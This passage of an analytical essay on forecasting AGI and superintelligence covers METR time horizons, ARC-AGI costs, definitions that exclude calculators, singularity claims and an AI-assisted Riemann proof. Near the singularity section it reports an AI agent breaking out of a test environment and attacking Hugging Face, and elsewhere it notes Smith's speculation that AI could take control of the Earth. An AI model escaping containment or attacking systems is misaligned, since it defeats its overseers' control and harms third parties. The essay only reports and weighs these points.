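The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error equals about 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 207 days, it shifts a forecast by eight months, which is tolerable.

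The choice of tasks affects a model's measured time horizon more than the statistics do, and METR (2026) estimates that it often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR counted only its private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

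Some doublings on METR's chart are harder than others, so equal steps on it are not equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An hour of human work is still a better unit than a percentage of the way to human level, because someone can time it.

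### ENIAC's sixty-year horizon

A calculator is a good test of any measure based on human time. METR has never rated ENIAC, so the following comparison is an illustration, not a METR result. ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second, while each of Prony's workers did up to 1,000 a day.

5,000 × 3,600 = 18,000,000 additions in an hour

18,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 18,000 days of human work

18,000 ÷ 300 = 60 years, at 300 working days a year

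If the length of a task is just the time a person would need for it, an hour of running gave ENIAC a horizon of 60 years in 1946, more than 3,000 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. A second hour would have doubled that horizon to 120 years.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By this rule, adding 18 million unrelated pairs of numbers is a short task repeated 18 million times. At Prony's rate, assuming an eight-hour day, each addition takes about half a minute.

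The rule removes the sixty years but doesn't solve the whole problem. Each step in calculating a shell's path depends on where the shell was a moment earlier, so people can't split up the work. The path in ENIAC's demonstration took human computers three days. ENIAC therefore had a horizon of at least three working days on shell paths, longer than that of Opus 4.6 on software, but nobody would conclude that ENIAC was closer to a human mind.

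METR's measure is useful because its tasks are varied. ENIAC would have failed almost all of them, because it could not read the instructions. A long horizon on one kind of task is weak evidence of ability at anything else, and even a varied suite gives good evidence only about work that resembles its tasks.

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues chose them to capture the skills that research and software engineering require. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. After enlarging the suite in January, METR (2026) acknowledged how important it is to define which tasks it wants to measure.

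Most jobs are messier than the tasks METR uses to test AI. An office manager has to know who is feuding with whom, and no program can score how well she handled it. METR (2026) points out that people usually collaborate on projects that last months, whereas none of its tasks at the time involved interacting with a person. How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues took jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

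METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for software is 40 hours, a domain a thousand times behind has a horizon of 2.4 minutes. If that horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would take about three years to reach 40 hours.

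AI ability is uneven even within one field. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The November update added tasks that require judgement, including one in which AI systems had to design new tests that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that AI also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

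Results from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one area. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, far shorter than the working-week horizon on METR's suite.

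Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success. He estimates that the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while figures based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, since he had to convert scores on another index into METR's hours. Some of the jobs people gave the agents may also have been impossible, an objection he replies to. Still, only a very large error could explain a 33-fold gap, and Naam is right that success on tidy tasks exaggerates what AI can do in an ordinary office.

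### What a score costs

A time horizon also leaves out the price of running the machine, which matters for any definition of AGI that requires the machine to be as cheap as a person, as Davidson's does.

The clearest early example comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by François Chollet in which the solver sees a few coloured grids, works out the hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. In December 2024 Chollet reported that an early version of o3 had scored 75.7%, at about $20 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which implies a cost of about $3,400 a puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later thought the true figure might be nearer $30,000. Chollet estimated that paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5.

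So o3 was near human level on the puzzles and hundreds of times too expensive. A forecaster who looked only at the score would have missed this, but one who took the cost as a lasting barrier would have made a worse mistake. Harder versions of the test followed, and AI has caught up with them quickly:

- **ARC-AGI-2.** The released version of o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.
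- **ARC-AGI-3.** People could solve every one of its environments when it launched in March 2026, and the leading AI systems scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Astra's perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A score therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget, and an employer deciding whether to use the model needs to know which tools and budget produced the score.

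Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that price, heavy use of AI is still far from a cheap replacement for one worker, though the figure doesn't give the price of a single task.

### What forecasters infer in late 2026

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

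Mathematics is a favourable case for training AI because a computer can check a proof. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is much harder, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Patel's date for AI researchers seems easier to defend than his date for every field, because AI research includes a lot of coding and many experiments with measurable results, while family therapy includes little of either.

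Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also from November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would soon run short of machines for them to use. The two disagree by less than the ten years between 2030 and 2040, because full automation is harder than matching experts.

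METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides new evidence on Erdil's argument. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away.

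One doubling of speed is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding still counts against any forecast that assumes a constant pace, including the one from Hanson's survey. It doesn't refute Erdil's argument, because a shortage of computing power might only start to slow progress once AI does nearly all the research.

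The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. Its December 2025 model put the automation of coding several years later. Both forecasts depend heavily on whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

There is a good reason to expect that they will. An AGI could presumably do a project of any length that people can do, so its time horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. But if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. When the first doubling takes d months and each later one is a fraction s shorter, all of them together take d/s months. Starting in November 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date depends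 on s as follows:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Total time | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 months | Late 2029 |
| 5% | 72 months | Late 2032 |
| 2% | 180 months | Late 2041 |

These percentages are only examples, and the chart is too noisy for us to choose between them. A change too small to detect from one doubling to the next moves the predicted date by twelve years.

A model like the AI Futures Project's can be more useful for comparing two courses of action than for giving a date. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the group estimated that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The difference can be estimated in days even though the date itself could move by decades, because much of the uncertainty about the date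 affects both scenarios equally and cancels out when the forecasters subtract one from the other.

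## Calculators in current definitions of superintelligence

As of late 2026, forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive range from a few years to several decades away, and some people think it is already here. Part of this disagreement is about the definition. Calculators are a good test case for a definition because they have been superhuman at arithmetic for about a century, yet almost nobody calls them superintelligent. A definition should exclude them for a reason that wouldn't also exclude a machine that is superintelligent.

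### Breadth and skill

Bostrom doesn't count calculators as superintelligent because they are narrow. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he observes that bats interpret sonar better than humans do, calculators outperform us in arithmetic, and chess programs beat us at chess. He expected software to take over more and more specific tasks, but he thought the profound issues would arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

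Requiring superhuman performance in "virtually all domains" easily excludes calculators and chess engines. A leading language model is harder to place, because it knows something about every academic subject but is worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether it qualifies depends on how you divide mental work into domains. Calculators, for example, cover very little if arithmetic is one domain, but the same calculators cover more if long division, square roots and compound interest are separate domains.

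In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure breadth and skill separately. They compared each system's performance with that of people and recorded whether the system was narrow or general. The table uses their 2023 examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
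| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated toy blocks | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least equal to the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | In the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess engine | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

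Morris and colleagues put the calculator at Level 0, the bottom of the table, because they didn't count it as AI, which neither of their two measurements covers. Its performance should put it at Level 5 with Stockfish, since it is better than everyone at arithmetic. SHRDLU is at Level 1 even though it also only follows rules people wrote, so that can't be why the calculator is at Level 0. Most likely, people had stopped treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence long before 2023 but still treated moving toy blocks on command as one.

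A leading language model of late 2026 would rank above the ChatGPT of 2023. It can finish software tasks that take a person a working week, so it probably qualifies for at least Level 2 in many kinds of desk work. But its ability is too uneven for any single level to describe it well.

### A score that stops at human level

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced levels with a score out of 100, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test results correlate in people. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 columns below show their results. They didn't rate a calculator or a chess engine, so those two columns are estimates based on their list of tests.

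| Ability | Calculator | Chess engine | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
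| Speed | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 27 | 57 |

The calculator scores zero for mathematics because even the arithmetic test includes word problems, where a person would have to work out which calculation to enter. It earns its only point for doing sums quickly. The chess engine, Stockfish, ranks below the calculator with a total of zero, because chess isn't on the list and the engine can't plan anything except chess moves.

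No score on this scale could show that a machine is superintelligent, because the maximum represents a well-educated adult. A calculator that adds a billion times faster than such an adult still gets one point. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proves a famous conjecture would score no higher in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to measure what one educated person can do, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. Their score could help date AGI, but forecasters of superintelligence need another scale.

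### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would abandon the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles ours, from strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that one such error doesn't prove a system is stupid, just as optical illusions don't prove that we are. A high IQ score doesn't prove that a machine has broad ability either, because even if IQ scores go along with other abilities in people, that is evidence from only one species.

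Calculators and chess engines are still narrow on this view. Language models are "savant systems", a category Chilson and Schwitzgebel take from the philosopher Susan Schneider. These systems are more general than a chess program, narrower than a person in some respects and superhuman in others. Schneider warns that people who wait for an AI that behaves just like us may miss the arrival of something very powerful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such systems are much more likely than an all-round superintelligence, because machines built so differently from us will probably keep some weaknesses.

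Their objection that any weighting of the tasks is arbitrary is stronger against partial scores than against the endpoint. A machine that is better than people at every task comes out ahead under any weighting, and Bostrom's "virtually all" is close to that case. So a forecaster who can't say how far along AI is may still be able to recognise a superintelligence, if one ever appears.

### The case for specialists

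Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think generality is the wrong goal. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player of all time, isn't good at chess compared with a computer, and that his play impresses us only because people in general are bad at the game. They conclude that human ability is a poor standard for machines.

One proposed goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. It is measured by how quickly it picks up new skills. A calculator fails completely by this measure because it never learns, and Stockfish can't learn a second game. A language model does better than either because it can often pick up a new task from a few examples. This seems a fairer reason for excluding the calculator than the one in *Levels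 of AGI*, since it would apply even if people still admired skill at arithmetic.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that people are general, because the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply, because with unlimited time and storage the Manchester computer of 1948 could also have run any learning program, if somebody had written one.

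Goldfeder and colleagues make a weaker case for specialists. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every problem, and conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. But the theorem covers all possible problems, most of which are patternless and useless. The problems people care about have a lot in common, which is why learning algebra makes physics easier. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help. They also allow that a general system could match the specialists by developing specialised internal parts, which makes it hard to see what result would count against their view.

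They admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful enough to count, so nobody can say when a machine has met the definition.

### Noah Smith's claim that superintelligence is here

The economist and blogger Noah Smith thinks superintelligence has already arrived. His argument, in a 2026 essay that Asia Times republished, goes roughly like this:

1. A hundred years ago, people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence.
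2. Computers far surpassed us at both. Because they were so narrow, people began to use the word for things machines still couldn't do, such as holding a conversation.
3. In the 2020s language models reached roughly human level at many of those things too.
4. The models are still computers, so they keep the old advantages in speed and memory.
5. The combination can do mental work that no person can, such as reading an entire scientific literature in a few minutes.

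In this argument, calculators and their successors provided the superhuman part first, and language models later supplied the "last mile". This reverses the usual sceptical argument, because if machines have had superhuman speed for generations, they only had to reach an ordinary human level at everything else to become superintelligent.

Smith accepts that AI is jagged but says human intelligence is too. He says that chimps have better working memory than people and his rabbit has better hearing, yet nobody concludes that people aren't truly intelligent.

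The fourth step needs more support than Smith gives it. A language model does not automatically have a calculator's speed, and GPT-5 got only three points out of ten for speed. A model can multiply two long numbers reliably by writing and running a small program, but so can a person with a laptop. François Chollet, whom Smith quotes in a later post on his blog Noahpinion, makes the general point that people can get most of AI's advantages from external tools.

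Smith answers that people still have to read what the tools produce and explain it to each other, which is slow. An AI can look for patterns spread across huge amounts of data, including some that may be too complicated for any person to grasp. He thinks language is an example, because linguists never found simple laws that explain it and language models learned to use it anyway. This answer is good for work like searching the scientific literature but poor for arithmetic, where the person with the laptop loses only a few seconds.

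Counting the human time a machine saves can also exaggerate its achievement, as it does with ENIAC and with an experiment Smith describes. The experiment connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested 6,000 combinations in each round. A researcher who manages 20 to 30 in a good month would need 17 to 25 years to test that many, but nobody would hire a chemist to try combinations for 20 years. The experiment cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, which is valuable but less than you might expect from that much work.

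The comparison with animals shows how a jagged intelligence could come to dominate, but today's AI lacks some of the abilities that let people do so. People outdid chimps largely because they could remember, plan and act for themselves over many years. Smith bets that AI could take control of the Earth if it also had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, highly capable robots and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI.

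Readers of Noahpinion objected to the word "superintelligence". One pointed out that people don't usually use it for an AI that is well below human level at many common-sense tasks. Another asked why, if AI was so clever, a physicist who praised it had still spent months on a project with it. This reader preferred to call it a "very impressive calculator".

The first reader is right about the usual meaning. Smith's standard is that AI can do mental tasks no human can do, but his own essay includes a computer that met this standard in the 1970s. Mathematicians used it to prove the four-colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs, by checking far more cases than people could. By that standard alone, superintelligence is about fifty years old. Smith can avoid this result only by also requiring breadth, and then he has to say how much is enough.

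### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Other people announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, which is a slightly different claim. Some of them had different things in mind:

- **Sam Altman.** In July he told a podcast that we are now in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that ten years earlier Altman and his colleagues used to discuss superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves.
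- **Elon Musk.** Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as writing, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."
- **Stripe.** In an August letter to investors, the payments company Stripe (2026) dated the beginning to 1 January. It had seen a large change in long-run trends, including a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies.
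- **Jack Clark.** In October the Anthropic co-founder gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. The text is in his newsletter, where Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, calls it evident that we are in the early stages. His reason is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously.

Hassabis was more cautious, predicting that in ten years we will realise we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

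None of these statements amounts to a claim that AI greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Musk's reason is the closest to the calculator argument and has the same gap, because whether it supports that claim depends on how many things "many" covers.

Stripe's claim is the easiest to check, because governments count new companies. But the number of new companies could surge without a superintelligence if ordinary AI tools made companies cheap to start. Stripe calls the singularity a fuzzy term and says it "decided" on the date, and trends rarely change exactly on January 1. The letter also announces Stripe's largest acquisition, a company that routes requests to AI models, so investors had a reason to want to hear that everything was changing. Still, Stripe seems to believe its claim. The letter presents private ownership as an advantage in such unpredictable times, which Axios'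 *Scoop* (2026) takes as a sign that any stock-market listing is on indefinite hold.

If the singularity means Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines without us, it had not happened by August. Axios points out that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. In October METR found that AI's work was probably speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, so the claim that AI cannot make itself smarter is now too strong if it covers AI that helps people build its successor.

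Musk was responding to a post about recent AI advances, including a July incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, didn't accept the incident as proof. The agent was trying to complete a task people had given it rather than a goal it had set itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

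### Newport, and better equipment

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) rejects the claim that superintelligence is close. He argues that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that if it is, we are many key innovations away and making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He regards the idea that models will work out the rest by improving themselves as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

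Newport is right that Good's argument is old and doesn't cover how to build the first machine. But the argument's age isn't evidence against it, just as the 1847 notice isn't evidence against today's forecasts. Newport also doesn't list the missing innovations or name a task that language models will fail at, so there is no good way to score his prediction.

He also points out that AI includes much more than language models. Programs that beat people at games, predict protein shapes or drive cars have very little to do with language models, which is a reason not to treat all these successes as stages of a single project.

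Another objection accepts that AI will outperform us but denies that this makes it more intelligent. On this view, a machine with more speed, more memory and the ability to copy itself has better equipment but does the same kinds of thinking as we do, just as a crane does the same lifting as a person but with more power. A calculator surpasses everyone at arithmetic, but we don't credit it with a superior mind. The objection holds that the main danger is an ordinary mistake made at enormous speed and scale.

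The distinction between equipment and intelligence makes sense, but it matters less for Bostrom's definition, which concerns performance. A machine that thought exactly like a good engineer but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A rival company would face the same competition even if we called the machine merely well equipped. The calculator comparison doesn't settle how to classify such a machine, because it would combine speed with a breadth that calculators lack.

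### The Riemann hypothesis

Smith published his essay and Newport his post before the most famous AI result of 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed had gone unproved since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

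The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms both that proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on 25 November. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

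After this, it is hard to call AI a very impressive calculator. Mauchly told his student that somebody always has to know which arithmetic to ask the machine for. Alpöge knew which theorem to ask for, but nobody knew the steps of the proof.

The result also supports the view of Smith, who had written that he would be surprised if AI did not achieve superhuman reasoning in mathematics. A mathematician who reads Noahpinion thought Smith was far too confident that AI would ever beat the best mathematicians. Another reader had never heard of an AI translating a published paper into Lean on the first attempt. Alpöge and Claude's task was different, and they may have needed many attempts, but the 17 million lines suggest that writing Lean is no longer much of an obstacle.

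In a later post, Smith describes another success, in which an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. He adds that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help understand the solution. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues would have had more reason to expect a proof like this from a system built for mathematics, but it came from Claude, which people also use to draft emails. They could reply that Claude has developed specialised parts for mathematics, or that a dedicated system would have found the proof sooner, though nobody has run that comparison.

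The proof weakens the impression Newport gives that language models have little chance of surpassing the best experts at anything important. It doesn't refute him, because it comes from a single, unusually favourable domain.

It also complicates the argument about equipment, which implies that people can follow any truly intelligent result given enough time. Someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 300 days a year, would need almost 20 years to read the first version of the proof and 26 working days to read the shorter one. People can probably follow the proof, but only because someone shortened it first.

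### Why so little changed

In the later post on Noahpinion, Smith writes that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here", but he is puzzled by how normal life still seems. He notes that people still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay, and that productivity growth is decent but not amazing.

One possible explanation is that ordinary intelligence is already close to the useful limit at many tasks. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which soon makes little difference. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to beat people easily at games like chess but to have no meaningful lead over trained people at forecasting elections, because elections depend so much on chance.

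If they are right, machines may be unable to meet Bostrom's definition in some domains because people already perform close to the limit. If trained forecasters called 75% of close elections correctly, and chance stopped even a perfect forecaster from calling more than 80%, no machine could "greatly exceed" people at that task. If enough of the domains people care about are like this, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will never arrive, even if machines transform mathematics and everything that depends on it. Anyone predicting its arrival would have to leave such domains out or settle for a machine that comes as close to perfect as possible.

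Smith suggests that AI could still transform the economy without being much cleverer than we are, because a company can make more of it by building more data centres. It could also record and combine the thousands of small tricks that skilled workers use but can't explain. He may be right, but both advantages come from having more ordinary intelligence and don't require AI to greatly exceed the best people at anything.

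### Two explanations of the AI effect

How people treat the Riemann proof in ten years will depend partly on the AI effect, which Pamela McCorduck described in her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet." Taken literally, that definition means no machine could be intelligent at anything it had already done, so superintelligence would never arrive.

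A common explanation is that people are protecting their status. Scientific American attributes this view to Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that when machines gain an ability we thought was uniquely human, we reclassify it as merely mechanical. The alternative is that people assumed a task needed general intelligence and corrected themselves when a machine without it did the task.

Arithmetic and chess both fit the second explanation fairly well, because Prony's workers and Deep Blue showed how little general ability the tasks required.

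The muted response to GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test looks more like moving the goalposts. A friend of the Scientific American writer thinks people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. That is probably true, but it doesn't show whether we have since become defensive or better informed, because they would have been impressed in either case. They had never seen a machine that could chat fluently and still give silly advice, so they would have assumed that a fluent machine would also give sensible advice.

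An experiment could better separate the two explanations. Researchers would pick a task that few people have thought about, such as working out the shape of a protein, and ask several groups how much intelligence it takes. They would tell one group that a machine can do it, but not how, and teach another group the method without mentioning that a machine uses it. The first group's ratings should fall if people are protecting their status, and the second group's should fall if people are learning what the task involves.

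Hearing that a machine can do a task also suggests that there may be a simple method, so a third group could be told that pigeons can do it. People who are only updating their view of the task's difficulty should rate it lower after hearing about the pigeons too. If people lower their rating much more after hearing about the machine, pride is a likely reason, though they might also believe that machines succeed by simpler methods than pigeons do.

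Researchers could also test whether the demotion is justified by checking, across many AI systems, whether the ones that do well at the task also do well at unrelated ones. We could infer almost nothing about Deep Blue's other abilities from its skill at chess, so chess deserved its demotion as a milestone. If the systems that are best at research mathematics are also best at planning a warehouse move or spotting a suspicious invoice, it would be unreasonable to dismiss mathematics in the same way.

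How AGI is defined matters for contracts as well as forecasts. Under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, which affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If the panel counts only work that people are still paid to do, it will leave out jobs that machines have already taken over, such as calculating firing tables, which about 200 people once did for the US Army. That could build the AI effect into the contract. The panel could avoid this by fixing the list of work in advance.

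The Riemann proof may become a test of the two explanations, because very few people can have thought beforehand that proving the hypothesis would take no intelligence. Mathematicians can now study the shorter version. If it is mostly brute checking of cases, as with the four-colour theorem, they will have good reason to think less of the problem. If it contains a beautiful new idea and they still dismiss it because a machine produced it, they will struggle to argue that they are not just protecting their pride.

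## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets the main cases side by side and gives the position in late 2026.

| Tool and forecaster | Inference | Date given | Outcome | What counted as intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crank calculator: the *Expounder*, 1847 | Better versions will plan their own repairs and out-think us | None | Nothing to score | Doing sums |
| Babbage's engines: *Harper's Weekly*, 1873 | Machines that surpass us in one department may do so in others | None | Nothing to score | Mathematics and chess |
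| Stored-program computer: Turing, 1950 | With the right program, it could pass for a person | About 2000 | 2025 | Conversation |
| Early problem-solving programs: Simon and Newell, 1957 | Rules of thumb will soon win the chess championship | 1967 | 1997 | Chess, proofs, composing music |
| The same programs: Simon, 1960 | Machines will do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet | Solving problems by rule of thumb |
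| Large computers: Good, 1965 | A machine that designs machines will set off an intelligence explosion | By 2000 | Not yet | Every intellectual activity |
| Chess computers: Kurzweil, 1990 | Playing strength will keep rising past the best human | 2000 | 1997 | Chess, for many people until Deep Blue won |
| Price curve from adding machines: Moravec, 1988 | Hardware will match the brain, and humanlike machines will follow | Supercomputer by 2010, humanlike PC about 2028 | Supercomputer in 2004, the rest still open | Seeing and moving as well as reasoning |
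| The same curve: Kurzweil, 2005 | As above, with ever faster doubling | Hardware about 2023, human level by 2029 | Hardware late, the rest still open | Anything a person can do |
| Experts' impressions: Hanson, 2012–17 | Each field will continue at its past pace | A century or more | Open, but language went much faster | Human level in each research field |
| AI time horizons: METR, 2025 | Steady doubling will continue | Month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031 | Ahead of schedule | Finishing long software tasks |
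| Language models: Smith, 2026 | Human breadth plus a computer's speed is already superintelligence | Already here | Depends on the definition | Mental work no person can do |

### Which dates came true

Seven of these dates have passed. Four concerned the tool's own task or its computing power, and two of those were right: Kurzweil's for chess and Moravec's for supercomputers. Simon and Newell's date for chess was thirty years too early, and $1,000 still doesn't buy the computing power Kurzweil expected by 2023. The other three dates, from Turing, Simon and Good, concerned general ability or a test meant to stand for it, and all three were wrong.

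Forecasts about a tool's own task have done better, with two successes in four against none in three for the others, but seven cases are very few. If the two successes had fallen at random among the seven forecasts, both would have landed in that group of four 29% of the time (6 of 21 possible pairs). Adding another well-known case, McCarthy's lost bet that a program would beat David Levy by 1978, lowers that group's record to two out of five.

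Hindsight also biases the comparison. Nobody would still be asking when to expect a machine with general intelligence if one had already arrived, so anyone who asks today will find that every expired forecast of one has failed, however good the reasoning behind it. Moravec's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 could still prove right. These cases are also famous partly because people like to repeat bold failures and lucky hits, while a cautious forecast from 1962 that turned out roughly right may have been forgotten.

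Fixing the threshold in advance did not make the dates accurate, but it lets us see that they were wrong. Simon and Newell named the world championship, and Turing gave a pass mark and a time limit, yet both predictions were off by decades. Without a fixed threshold, nobody can show that the *Expounder*'s writer was wrong, and the argument over Smith's claim is mostly about where to put a threshold now that the machines exist.

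The two successes also share a long record of measurements. Kurzweil had decades of chess results and Moravec had decades of prices, whereas Simon and Newell had a couple of weak programs. A long record isn't enough by itself. Kurzweil's hardware forecast used one that went back to the early 1900s, but it failed because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

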